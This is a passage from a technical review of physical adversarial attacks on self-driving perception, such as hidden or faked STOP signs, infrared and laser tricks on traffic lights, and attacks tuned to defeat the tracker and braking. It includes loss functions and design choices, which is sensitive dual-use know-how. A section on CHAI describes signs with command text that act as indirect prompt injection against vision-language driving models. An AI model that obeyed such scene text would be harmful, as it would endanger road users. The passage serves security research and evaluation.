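All these figures are for white-box attacks, and results on other detectors varied much more. The RP2 posters, made for YOLOv2, hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 86% of frames in the laboratory but 40% outdoors. On other detectors outdoors, SIB patterns made for YOLOv3 mostly had success rates below 20%, while those made for Faster R-CNN reached 58 to 78%. FTE had success rates of 71 to 98% on four other detectors, but Jia and colleagues had trained these detectors on the same sign images as YOLOv5,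 which probably made them easier to fool.

### Taking out the ordinary misses

An attack success rate counts every frame in which the detector misses the altered sign. Suppose the detector finds the plain sign in a share b of frames and the altered sign in a share d. The reported success is then

1 − d = (1 − b) + (b − d).

The first bracket is the share of ordinary misses, and the second is the share added by the pattern. The pattern removes a fraction (b − d)/b of the detections the car would otherwise have made.

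Lu and colleagues' first test shows how misleading the uncorrected figure can be. The detector missed 71% of the repeated-steps signs at 0.5 m and 73% at 1.5 m, so by attack success rate the pattern worked about equally well at both distances. But the detector also missed 35% of the plain signs at 0.5 m and 72% at 1.5 m, so the pattern raised the miss rate by 36 percentage points at 0.5 m and by only one at 1.5 m. They photographed the plain signs in the same setting because, they warned, researchers have to separate a detector's natural errors from the effect of an attack.

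Wang and colleagues measured both rates for all three later attacks. They filmed full-size roadside STOP signs along a car's path, from 45 m away down to 4 m, and ran the detectors on at least 400 frames per distance band. They used the SIB team's own images but rebuilt RP2 and FTE because the original teams could not provide their code. The table shows the percentage of frames in which two of the detectors found the sign.

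| Distance | YOLOv2, plain sign | YOLOv2, RP2 | YOLOv5, plain sign | YOLOv5, FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100 | 58.2 | 100 | 91.2 |
| 5–10 m | 100 | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10–15 m | 71.3 | 76.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 15–20 m | 31.3 | 34.6 | 100 | 99.7 |
| 20–25 m | 0 | 0.1 | 98.7 | 88.2 |
| 25–30 m | 0 | 0 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| 30–35 m | 0 | 0 | 52.3 | 3.9 |
| 35–40 m | 0 | 0 | 25.3 | 0 |
| 40–45 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

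Wang and colleagues report an overall success rate of 71.2% for RP2, averaged over the nine distance bands. But YOLOv2 never detected the plain sign beyond 20 m, so even a blank sticker would have scored 100% in the five bands beyond that distance. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one, probably because of chance differences between the videos. The pattern reduced detection only within 10 m, about the range the RP2 team designed it for.

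The next table applies the correction to every combination that Wang and colleagues tested. They report only the first column of figures as the attack's success. The other columns are calculated here from their detection rates, again with each band weighted equally.

| Attack and detector | Reported success | Plain sign missed | Added by the pattern | Share of detections removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
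| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71% | 66% | 5 points | 14% |
| SIB, YOLOv3 | 53% | 44% | 9 points | 15% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53% | 44% | 9 points | 16% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41% | 26% | 15 points | 20% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5% | 0% | 5 points | 5% |

The ranking of the first four rows reverses when attacks are compared by how much they raised the miss rate instead of by reported success. RP2 has the highest reported success but raised the miss rate least, while FTE on YOLOv5 has the lowest and raised it most. YOLOv5 missed far fewer plain signs than YOLOv2, so the attack on it had more detections to remove, and its reported success included fewer ordinary misses.

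Weighting the distance bands equally also favours RP2, because the band from 4 to 5 m is only a fifth as long as the others, so a car at constant speed records a fifth as many frames there. When the bands are weighted by length, RP2 removed only about 5% of YOLOv2's detections, and FTE removed 22% of YOLOv5's.

At some distances, the effect was much larger than these averages suggest. FTE barely affected YOLOv5 between 5 and 20 m, but it removed 46% of the detections at 25–30 m, 93% at 30–35 m and all of them at 35–40 m. If the video had the example camera's 60° view and the software shrank it to 640 pixels, the sign would have been about 10 to 17 pixels wide at those distances. The attack was therefore strongest on a small sign that the detector could still find but was beginning to miss. Wang and colleagues' own attack, SysAdv, worked closer to the car, hiding the sign from YOLOv5 in 93%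 of frames at 20–25 m, compared with 12% for FTE.

Zhao and colleagues also ran YOLOv3 on a plain sign, so the same correction works for their original results. At 20–25 m, the detector found the plain sign in 85% of frames on average (72–93%, depending on the angle) and the patterned sign in 11%. The attack therefore removed 87% of detections at that distance, compared with 70% at 10–15 m, where YOLOv3 almost never missed the plain sign. SIB's advantage at long range is mostly real, at least up to 25 m.

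Wang and colleagues found a similar but much smaller effect when they tested SIB on YOLOv3. The pattern removed 52% of the detections at 20–25 m and none at 10–15 m. Part of the difference may come from the camera's path. Earlier teams usually moved the camera straight towards the sign and turned the sign to imitate other angles, while Wang and colleagues filmed from the path of a car passing the sign. When they repeated the original RP2 test, they measured 61.0% success within 30 feet, close to the 63.5% that Eykholt and colleagues reported. Along the car's path, the attack succeeded only 42% of the time at 4–5 m and 10% at 5–10 m.

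The gap is widest for FTE, which had a 96.5% success rate in the original road test but almost no effect within 20 m in the rebuilt version. The two tests used different signs and cameras, and a rebuilt attack may be weaker than the original. The original figure is also hard to correct. Jia and colleagues count a frame as a success only if the detector finds the ordinary sign and misses the altered one, which in principle excludes ordinary misses. But each video frame shows only one of the two signs, and the researchers do not explain how they matched frames from different videos.

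Their result allows few ordinary misses under this definition. At constant speed, a sixth of the frames from a 30 m approach are taken between 25 and 30 m. Even if all the failures occurred there, the detector would have had to find the ordinary sign in about 79% of those frames. That is possible, but Jia and colleagues also say that detection of the ordinary sign drops significantly beyond 25 m.

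Faster R-CNN was the only detector in Wang and colleagues' test that found the plain sign in every frame out to 45 m, so ordinary misses don't affect its results. It also found the sign with the SIB pattern in every frame up to 40 m, and in 53% of frames beyond that. Wang and colleagues call this anomalous because the SIB team, which supplied the pattern, had reported high success against Faster R-CNN. Wang's team suspects that its copy of the detector, from a different software library, had different weights. If so, a pattern can lose nearly all its effect on another copy of the same type of detector, which is a serious obstacle for an attacker who does not have the carmaker's software.

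## Attacks that add a false sign or change a signal

Poor detection of small objects makes a distant sign easier to hide, but it usually makes a false sign harder to add. If a detector misses a real STOP sign at 40 m, it will probably miss a fake one there too. Even so, researchers have made posters that several detectors mistake for signs from up to 30 m away, and patterns that cause software to classify a red light as green.

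### Raising a score instead of lowering it

A hiding attack has to suppress every box on a sign, but an appearing attack needs only one box to rise above the threshold. Zhao and colleagues design their posters by minimising

L = (1 − C) + β·Σ (p_j − y_j)²,

where C is the box's confidence that it contains an object, p_j is the probability it gives to class j, and β is a weight. The target y_j is 1 for a STOP sign and 0 for every other class.

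Suppose β = 1 and the detector gives an early version of the poster C = 0.1, with probabilities of 0.2 for a STOP sign and 0.8 for a kite. The loss is 0.9 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 2.18. If changes to the poster raise both C and the STOP probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.12. The simulated poster moves between training pictures, so for each picture the software finds the grid cell that contains the poster's centre and raises the score there.

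An attacker who wants a car to mistake one real sign for another, or a red light for a green one, is more constrained, because the pattern has to change the box's most probable class while keeping its confidence above the detection threshold. If the pattern disturbs the detector too much, the confidence falls below the threshold and the detector misses the object entirely.

### Why distance mostly protects the car

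A detector's ordinary misses raise the measured success rate of a hiding attack but lower that of an appearing attack. At distances where the detector finds no signs at all, even the best false sign has a 0% success rate. The baseline for an appearing attack is how often an ordinary poster causes the same false detection. That rate is normally close to zero, so the reported figures need little correction.

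The drawback of this protection is that a false sign first detected at close range leaves little time to react. A car at 65 mph covers 30 m in about a second. If it accepts a false STOP sign at 139 m, it can brake gently, and its software or driver has several seconds to notice the error. If it accepts the sign at 30 m, it can only brake abruptly or drive on.

Weak detection of small objects can also help the attacker directly. YOLOv3 has separate outputs for large, medium and small objects, and accepts a detection from any of them. Zhao and colleagues target the small-object output at every distance, because it relies on few pixels and is easier to fool. They use a poster with a smaller pattern nested in its centre. The whole poster looks small enough to trigger that output from far away, while only the central pattern does close up. A car that estimates distance from the size of the bounding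 box might detect the attack at close range, since a small box would place the sign well behind the poster.

### Posters that work best close up

Zhao and colleagues tested a poster 0.6 m wide outdoors, filming it with phones from up to 25 m away and running YOLOv3 on the videos. On a cloudy day, YOLOv3 detected a STOP sign in over 98% of frames at 5–10 m from every angle up to 60°. At 10–15 m, the rate was above 70% for angles up to 45°. From straight ahead, the rate stayed above 80% out to 25 m. On a sunny day, the rate dropped rapidly beyond 15 m, which the team attributes to reflections.

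Their hiding attack, by contrast, worked better far away than close up. Both results occur because YOLOv3 recognises sign-like objects less easily as they appear smaller.

In the drives from 25 m, the poster succeeded in 63% of frames on a straight road at 6 km/h and 76% at 30 km/h. When the car turned left at a crossroads, the figures were 81% and 78%. A passenger filmed towards the sign, which probably kept it in view longer than a fixed forward camera would. At 30 mph and 20 frames per second, the example camera records only four or five frames between 10 m and the point where a poster 4 m to the side leaves the view. Much of the range where the poster works best may therefore matter little on a straight road.

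In some cases, the appearing attack transferred to other detectors better than the hiding attack did. Outdoors, the poster made for YOLOv3 also fooled Faster R-CNN in 48% of frames and Mask R-CNN, another two-stage detector, in 56%. The hiding pattern fooled Mask R-CNN in only 9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to STOP signs, which makes them hard to hide and easy to fake. If so, lowering the confidence threshold to catch distant signs also makes the car easier to fool with false ones.

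SSD, a one-stage detector that could find a real STOP sign only up to 15 m away, was the hardest to fool. The poster fooled it in 8% of frames, even though the team had cut the videos to start at about 12.5 m, within its detection range.

### Disguised signs

A false sign is more useful to an attacker if people do not realise it is a false sign. In *DARTS* (2018), Sitawarin and colleagues altered images such as logos until a sign classifier labelled them as a chosen traffic sign. They also made signs that show different pictures from different angles, so that a driver and a camera at different heights could see different speed limits. These attacks targeted a classifier, so they provide little evidence about small, distant signs.

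Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, disguised false signs with a text-to-image model, software that draws pictures from a written description. Their attack, DiffSign, minimises

L = L_s + λ·L_d.

L_s measures how poorly the picture matches a description of the disguise, such as a ghost in place of the word STOP. L_d is the average of max(0, T − c)² over the boxes that overlap the picture most, where c is a box's confidence in the target sign and T is the detection threshold. With T = 0.5, a box at 0.3 adds 0.04 to the sum being averaged, and a box at 0.6 adds nothing. Once all these boxes are above the threshold, L_d is zero, and further optimisation can improve the disguise.

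In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. However, only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so it might still look odd to many people.

Ma and colleagues also removed one feature at a time from the description of a STOP sign. When they removed the word STOP, people recognised only 19% of the pictures as STOP signs, but 82% still fooled the detector. Removing the colour reduced the attack's success to 69%, and removing the shape reduced it to 62%. The detector apparently relies more on the red octagon than on the letters. This helps it find real signs at a distance, where the letters blur first, but it also makes it more likely to mistake other red shapes for signs.

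### DiffSign at different distances

The next table shows the percentage of frames in which detectors reported the false sign on a sunny day, with the camera directly in front of the poster. Ma and colleagues built the attack on YOLOv5, so the results for the other detectors are from transfer attacks. The second column shows how wide the 0.6 m poster appears in the example camera's image at the far end of each range.

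| Distance | Width in pixels | STOP, YOLOv5 | STOP, YOLOv11 | STOP, YOLOv4 | STOP, Faster R-CNN | 5 km/h limit, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 199 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| 5–10 m | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10–15 m | 66 | 80 | 95 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| 15–20 m | 50 | 99 | 87 | 44 | 100 | 94 |
| 20–25 m | 40 | 97 | 41 | 32 | 100 | 85 |
| 25–30 m | 33 | 81 | 62 | 17 | 100 | 70 |

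The attack almost never worked on YOLOv4 at 25–30 m, but Faster R-CNN detected the false STOP sign in every frame. Ma and colleagues suggest that the attack failed on YOLOv4 because that model is poor at detecting small objects. Testing YOLOv4 with a real STOP sign at the same distances would show whether they are right.

These tests stop at 30 m, where the poster is still 33 pixels wide on the example camera, just too large to count as a small object unless the software shrinks the frame. They can't show whether a false sign would work at 139 m, the distance at which a car at 65 mph has to begin gentle braking.

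In physical tests, DiffSign's success rate averaged 83.3% across all tested angles and three light conditions (sunshine, cloud and night). The false STOP sign had its lowest success rate, 47.8%, at night, while the false 5 km/h sign stayed above 96% in all three conditions.

Ma and colleagues also compared DiffSign with the poster from *Seeing isn't Believing* in 1,000 digital street scenes. Across eight detectors, DiffSign succeeded in an average of 82.7% of scenes and the older poster in 17.0%. The poster fooled YOLOv3, the detector its makers had used, in 98.6% of scenes, but no other detector in more than 20.4%. The false signs were 60 to 150 pixels wide, so this comparison provides no evidence about small objects either.

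In a driving simulator, the car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs and never for the older poster. On YOLOv3, DiffSign worked from as far as 30 m, while the older poster worked only from about 15 m, too late to affect the simulated car's decision. Late recognition therefore made the simulated car safer, although another car might brake abruptly at 15 m instead of ignoring the sign.

### DiffSign on two commercial cars

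Ma and colleagues then tested cars from two leading brands, without access to their software. They drove each car past a false sign ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the poster in front of the car or to the side. The false sign was a 5 km/h speed limit or, on one of the cars, a "Children Crossing" warning. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs. The researchers do not give the total number of runs, but 29 successes in 30 would round to 97%.

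This is the strongest evidence that a disguised sign can fool closed software, but the figure can't be compared with per-frame success rates. A run counted as a success if the false sign appeared on the car's display, and one brief detection can be enough for that because commercial systems may keep a sign in memory. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the car recognised the poster from 60 m away or only as it passed. The test also covered only recognition, so it doesn't show whether the car would brake.

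### Projected signs and infrared patterns

Attackers can also add a false sign by projecting an image of one. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, a paper for a February 2026 security conference, mention earlier attacks that project images too briefly for people to notice. The best known is described in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), by Nassi and colleagues. These phantoms are pictures of ordinary objects, such as road signs, and need no optimised pattern. A detector that reports one has recognised the picture correctly but cannot tell from the image that there is no physical sign.

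A phantom should therefore be detectable from about as far away as a real sign of the same size and contrast. Sunlight washes out the projection and shortens that range. The projection can be brief. A camera running at 20 frames per second records a half-second projection in ten frames, more than the four consecutive detections that the Apollo tracker setting requires.

Zimmer and colleagues change how software reads a real sign by projecting an infrared pattern. People cannot see the pattern, but many car cameras record it because manufacturers leave out infrared filters to improve vision in the dark. Most of the attacks target a classifier. The attacker needs to know only the probabilities it gives for each test image, not its internal weights.

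The team made ten patterns for each goal. The table's first results column shows the percentage of these patterns that worked outdoors with a fixed camera. The camera was 4 m from the sign for the first four goals and 7 m from it for hiding. The other columns show the percentage of frames in which the attack worked during drives that began 30 m away.

| Goal | Fixed camera | Driving at 10 km/h | Driving at 30 km/h |
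|---|---|---|---|
| Read a speed limit as the lowest limit | 90 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Read a speed limit as the highest limit | 80 | 93.7 | 90.0 |
| Read a STOP sign as a speed limit | 100 | 96.3 | 84.5 |
| Read a sign as any other sign | 100 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Hide the sign | 100 | 79.8 | 85.7 |

These tests provide little evidence about small signs. The team varied the camera's position in detail only at distances of 4 to 9 m, where a 0.75 m sign is at least 138 pixels wide on the example camera. The digital test of hiding attacks included only signs larger than 32 × 32 pixels, which excludes small objects.

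Daylight probably limits the attack more than distance does. In digital tests on German speed limits, the attack made the classifier read the lowest limit in 96% of cases in near darkness (10 lux) and 92% at 2,000 lux, but only 41% at 4,000 lux and 5% at 5,000 lux. The outdoor tests with a fixed camera were done at about 1,000 lux. Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 on a sunny one. With the light source that Zimmer and colleagues modelled, the attack is therefore mainly dangerous at dusk, at night or in deep shade.

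The researchers tested publicly available models, not a carmaker's system, but they informed companies including Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla of their findings. In digital tests, patterns made for one classifier fooled a different one in 56 to 77% of cases.

### Turning a red light green

A distant traffic light should be easier to alter than a sign, because its meaning depends on the colour and position of a few pixels. But an attacker cannot easily cover the lamp. If the detector misses the light, the map-based systems described earlier still have its location and report "unknown", which is far less dangerous than a false green.

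Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, therefore tried to change the reported colour while keeping the box in place. They put a printed patch near the light and left the light itself untouched. It was a white-box attack that minimised

L = α·L_cls + β·L_box + γ·L_tv + δ·L_green.

L_cls is low when the detector classifies a red light as green, and L_box is low when the box stays on the light. L_tv favours smooth colours. L_green penalises green areas in the patch, because the detector might otherwise report a separate green light on the patch. The weights differed between tests, and some tests left out one or more terms.

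The results varied with the setting, and the paper reports them mainly as descriptions and example images, without success rates.

| Setting | Detector | Effect on a red light |
|---|---|---|
| Images from four traffic light datasets | YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 | Often read as green; in two datasets, some lights disappeared or extra ones appeared |
| Printed patch and a mobile light, without L_box | YOLOv7 | Red suppressed; false green lights could appear |
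| Printed patch and a mobile light, with L_box | YOLOv7 | Red suppressed, but no green reported |
| Printed patch and a self-driving research car | YOLOv8 in a larger system with a map | Sometimes read as green under an overcast sky |

The digital tests included small lights. In BSTLD, the dataset that was easiest to attack, the average light covers 11 × 23 pixels, roughly what the example camera would record at 45 m. Pavlitska and colleagues attribute BSTLD's vulnerability to its small number of classes. The small size of its lights may not be the reason, since the attack worked better on the larger lights when an image contained several. The patch shrinks with the light, so it covers few pixels at long range.

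A detector can also miss a traffic light without any attack because the light is too close. In photographs of a mobile light, a type used at construction sites, taken from 2 to 10 m away, the detector found the light reliably only beyond 6 m, because at shorter distances it looked larger than the lights in the training images. An attack using a patch designed to keep the detector's bounding box in place changed red to green in digital images, but in real ones it only stopped the detector from detecting the red light. The smallest of three patches lost its effect as distance increased, while the two larger ones worked about equally well at all tested distances.

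The research car combined several cameras, a map and recent detections. At what Pavlitska and colleagues call "medium distances", the car read the red light as green and drove on without slowing. Closer in, the reading switched between red and green, and the car alternated between keeping its speed and braking fully. Within 2 m, it always recognised the red light, but too late to stop before the line. The team gives the test distances as 1 to 7 m but describes the switching as a problem below 7 m, so it is unclear how far away the steady false green began.

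Even at 7 m, a lamp is about 71 pixels wide on the example camera, so the usual difficulty of detecting small objects played no obvious part. These distances are also rare at American junctions, where the main lamps are generally at least 12 m beyond the stop line.

Under a bright, clear sky, the attack only slightly reduced the system's confidence. At a junction with several lights for the same lane, attacking one failed because the car relied on the others. The system also used its map to discard false lights that appeared in the wrong place.

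### Lasers and other lights

Pavlitska and colleagues describe two laser attacks on traffic light recognition. In *Rolling Colors* (2022), Yan and colleagues aimed a laser at the car's camera. Most car cameras probably read an image row by row, so a flickering laser can colour some rows and leave others unchanged. This made YOLOv4 and Apollo classify red lights as green and green lights as red, in simulation and in real tests with stationary and moving cameras. Changing green to red worked better than changing red to green.

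The attacker had to track the moving camera and synchronise the laser with it. Distance probably makes this harder, because the coloured band has to fall on the lamp, and a lamp 5 pixels tall occupies only five rows of the image.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) aimed a laser at a traffic light from up to 25 m away. They tested only the network that classifies the light's colour, not the detector that finds the light. In indoor tests with a slow vehicle, up to 100% of attempts succeeded.

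A third attack adds a signal instead of changing one. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) used infrared LEDs to create a red light that a camera records but people cannot see. The attack can make a car stop for no visible reason, but it does not change a red light to green.

Results from attacks tested only on digital images are harder to interpret. Yang and Yang (2024) tried to fool Apollo's traffic light software by altering the whole of each of 400 selected images. They counted an attack as successful if the software missed the light, moved the detection box off it or got its colour wrong. A single success rate for all three does not show how often the software would wrongly report a green light.

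### Signs that give orders

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and responds in text. DriveLM, for example, answers questions such as "What is ahead?" before choosing an action. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked such systems with signs that contain readable commands.

Unlike an attack that fools a detector, this one can make the model decide wrongly even when it reads the sign correctly, because the model treats words in the scene as instructions. This problem is known as indirect prompt injection. A conventional sign detector isn't vulnerable to it because it only assigns objects to a fixed list of classes.

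A sign's wording alone is often not enough to mislead the model. In one example, DriveLM, running on the language model GPT-4o, correctly stopped for pedestrians crossing the street despite a sign reading "Proceed", but it drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colours. CHAI therefore searches for both the text and its appearance, including font, size and position, and tests each combination on several images of the scene. The attacker can query the model and knows its general instructions, but does not know its weights.

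The attack succeeded in 81.8% of cases on DriveLM and at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle, neither of which is a production car. Burbano and colleagues report that it worked on the vehicle under varying lighting and viewing conditions, but the overall success rate does not show how far away the sign remained legible.

Distance should limit this attack more than it limits a false STOP sign. On the example camera, a STOP sign 50 m away is 25 pixels wide, and a detector can recognise it by its colour and outline. This attack requires the model to read whole words, but at 50 m, letters 15 cm tall are only 5 pixels tall. At 25 m, they are 10 pixels tall in the full frame, but only 3 if the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels.

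## When missed detections lead to a missed stop

A car stops at a STOP sign if its tracker has the sign in memory when braking has to begin, and a few detections at the right distance are enough for that. So a pattern that hides the sign in 70% of frames does not make the car run it 70% of the time. In one set of simulations, published attacks with high success rates caused no violations until researchers redesigned them to account for the tracker and the brakes.

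### The tracker's two rules

A typical tracker creates a track, its record of an object, after the detector has found the object in H frames in a row, so that a brief false detection doesn't stop the car. It deletes the track after R misses in a row, so that a brief miss doesn't erase a real sign. Wang and colleagues tested H = 4 and R = 6 from Apollo, H = 3 and R = 5 from the open driving platform Autoware.AI, and H = 4 and R = 40 from a research tracker.

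Suppose the detector finds the sign in each frame with probability d, independently of the other frames. It then misses the sign in all R given frames with probability (1 − d)^R, and finds it in all H given frames with probability d^H.

| Detection rate | Six misses in a row | 40 misses in a row | Four detections in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 12% | under 0.001% | 0.8% |
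| 50% | 1.6% | practically 0 | 6% |
| 90% | 0.0001% | practically 0 | 66% |

These chances apply to one particular group of frames. Over 20 frames at a 50% detection rate, the tracker has a 48% chance of getting four detections in a row at some point, and a 12% chance of getting six misses in a row. An attack that hides the sign in half the frames is therefore more likely to keep the tracker from recording the sign than to make it drop a sign it has already recorded.

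The tracker is even less likely to lose the sign if it keeps undetected objects for many frames. At 20 frames per second, 40 frames last two seconds, in which a car at 35 mph travels 31 m. If the tracker records the sign at 35 m and keeps it for 40 frames, it still has the sign at 4 m, even if the detector never finds it again. If it keeps the sign for only six frames, the car travels less than 5 m before the tracker drops it.

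### The system-critical range

How much a miss matters depends on the car's distance from the sign. Once the car is closer to the stop line than its minimum braking distance, it can't stop in time even if the detector finds the sign in every frame. Far from the sign, a miss does no harm if the tracker gets enough detections later. Wang and colleagues call the distances between these two the "system-critical range", which runs from the minimum braking distance to the distance at which the detector begins to find an unaltered sign at a low rate.

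The next table uses their maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² and a far end of 35 m, which fits their results for YOLOv5. It treats the sign as standing at the stop line.

| Speed | Braking distance | Frames between 35 m and that point, at 20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 44 |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 30 |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 19 |

A faster car has fewer frames in which to record the sign, and the sign is smaller in all of them. The last few frames before the braking point matter most, because the tracker has no time to rebuild a track it loses there. At 35 mph, a half-second delay before the brakes act moves the near end of the critical range from 20 m to 28 m, leaving only 7 m.

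### High success rates and no violations

To see how the detection rates from their road footage would affect a car, Wang and colleagues ran a full driving system in the simulator SVL, on a map of San Francisco at noon on a sunny day. In each frame, the simulator provided the correct detection of the sign, and their software randomly deleted it with a probability equal to the footage's miss rate at that distance. They counted a violation when the car crossed the stop line.

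They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed from different starting positions. They report no violations, although the attacks hid the sign in up to 71% of frames on average across the distance bands. With the SIB pattern on YOLOv3, for example, the car still stopped because the detector found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m, and at 30 mph the car has to brake about 15 m from the line. The tracker therefore had the sign in memory well before the braking point.

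The car also seems to have run unaltered stop signs in some settings. Wang and colleagues limited a later comparison to settings in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, and this excluded YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. However, their first table of results lists no violations for that sign at any speed. YOLOv2 never detected the unaltered sign beyond 20 m, which is about the braking distance at 35 mph, so a car that relied on it could run the sign without any attack.

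### An attack built around the brakes

Wang and colleagues then developed SysAdv, a way of adapting existing hiding attacks to the whole driving system. It leaves the attack's loss function alone and changes the sign sizes used to optimise the pattern. SysAdv uses only sizes that occur within the critical range, and draws each size s_i with probability

p(s_i) = (1/s_i²) / Σ (1/s_k²),

which matches how often a camera records each size at constant speed. On the example camera, a 0.75 m sign is 36 pixels wide at 35 m and 62 pixels wide at 20 m, so the optimisation sees the smaller size about three times as often.

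They made new printed signs, filmed them on the road and repeated the simulation. They also tested each change separately. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car crossed the line.

| Attack, detector and speed | Original attack | 1/s² weighting only | Critical range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2, 25 mph | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
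| FTE, YOLOv3, 30 mph | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| FTE, YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| FTE, YOLOv5, 35 mph | 0 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

(The 10% result also needed an extra term that favours smooth patterns. Without it, the rate was zero.)

Together, the two changes raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. The weighting alone added 20 points and the restricted range alone added 28, but most of those two increases came from YOLOv2, which already had trouble detecting the plain sign. Without YOLOv2, the averages are 6 points for the weighting, 14 for the restricted range and 66 for both.

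The average success rate per frame predicted these results poorly. The original RP2 attack had a success rate of 71% but caused no violations, while SysAdv on YOLOv5 had a rate of 62% and made the car run the stop sign in all ten runs at 35 mph. Most of RP2's successes were at distances where the detector missed the plain sign anyway. SysAdv hid the sign from YOLOv5 in most frames at 20–25 m, where the detector almost always found a plain sign, so the detector's usual misses cannot explain the violations at 35 mph.

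SysAdv worked less well on slower cars because they can start braking closer to the sign. At 10–15 m, its pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in only 4% of frames, so a car at 25 mph had time to detect it and stop.

With ten runs per setting, the individual percentages are rough. Zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The jump from 0 to 100% is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 30% and 40% could easily be.

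### Other trackers, brakes and objects

Wang and colleagues also varied the tracker and the braking rate, using FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph. With braking at 6 m/s², the original attack caused no violations with any of the three trackers. With braking at 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. Across all six combinations of tracker and braking rate, the violation rate averaged 18% for the original attack and about 98% for SysAdv.

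The finding that older attacks had no effect therefore depends on hard braking. But the gentle-braking runs did not include a plain sign for comparison, and some of their violations might have happened without an attack. A car that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs 36 m to stop from 35 mph, and YOLOv5 found the plain sign in only 25% of frames at 35–40 m. The original pattern hid the sign almost completely beyond 30 m, so nearly every run with it should have ended in a violation. Violations were less frequent than that, so the simulated car apparently stopped in less distance than its braking setting implies.

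A longer memory did not help against SysAdv. With R = 40 and hard braking, the car still ran the stop sign every time, probably because the detector found the sign too rarely beyond 20 m for the tracker to create a track. Spatial memorization, in which a car remembers a detected sign until it passes the sign's position, would have the same limitation.

Pedestrians were easier to hide than signs. Wang and colleagues took an existing attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt, added the patterns digitally to their own videos, and fed the resulting detection rates into the simulator. Averaged over three detectors and three speeds, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with SysAdv. On YOLOv5, the original pattern caused collisions in none of the runs at 25 mph and 60% of runs at 35 mph. They do not give a collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes,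 so some of these collisions may come from missed detections that would have happened without the pattern. A car with lidar would have another way to detect a person.

For a car following another vehicle, errors at short range can matter more than errors far away. Chen and colleagues altered the image of the vehicle ahead in recorded video and measured the error in OpenPilot's distance estimate. The strongest attack caused an average error of 34 m when the vehicle was within 20 m, but about 8 m when it was 20 to 80 m away. They suggest this is because a nearby vehicle gives the attacker more pixels to alter. They did not test whether the error would change the car's braking.

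### When misses come in clusters

In the simulation, a miss in one frame did not affect the chance of a miss in the next. On a real road, consecutive frames show nearly the same sign against nearly the same background, so a detector that misses one frame is likely to miss the next. Suppose the detection rate is 50% and each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The chance of six misses in a row is then 30%, compared with 1.6% if frames were independent. Likewise, if each detection has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of four detections in a row rises from 6% to 36%.

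Clustering therefore makes it easier both to lose a track and to create one. Its effect on safety depends on when the clusters occur, so two patterns with the same average success rate could have opposite results. A run of misses just before the braking point is dangerous, but a run of detections slightly earlier may be enough to stop the car.

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found such clusters when they drove a camera towards a STOP sign with a printed SysAdv pattern. An undefended YOLO detector found the sign from 20 m to 12 m. It then missed the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, and in every frame between 8 and 4 m. Wu and colleagues say the attack failed beyond 12 m because the camera did not capture enough of the pattern. Under Apollo's settings, the tracker would have recorded this sign before the attack began to work, so a car at 30 or 35 mph would already have decided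 to brake. In Wang and colleagues' footage, by contrast, SysAdv worked best beyond 20 m, but the two teams used different prints, cameras and detectors.

Wang and colleagues' car also had no map or second sensor to catch a missed sign, and the detectors they attacked with SysAdv were already old. They did not try SysAdv on Faster R-CNN, which found the plain sign in every frame out to 45 m. A detector with that range gives the tracker many more chances to record the sign. The attacks were white-box, which is seldom possible against a car on sale. The simulations show that a well-designed attack can get past a tracker and a planner, but the violation rates do not apply to any particular car.

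### Later simulations of hidden signs

Wu and colleagues also tested SysAdv in a closed loop, using the driving system OpenCDA and the open-source simulator CARLA. Their car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the pattern on the sign, the undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. At 40 km/h (25 mph), it missed over half in one setting. Fully matching the pattern's brightness to its surroundings weakened the attack, but the car still missed more than 10% of stops. Lowering the detector's frame rate had much less effect than raising the speed.

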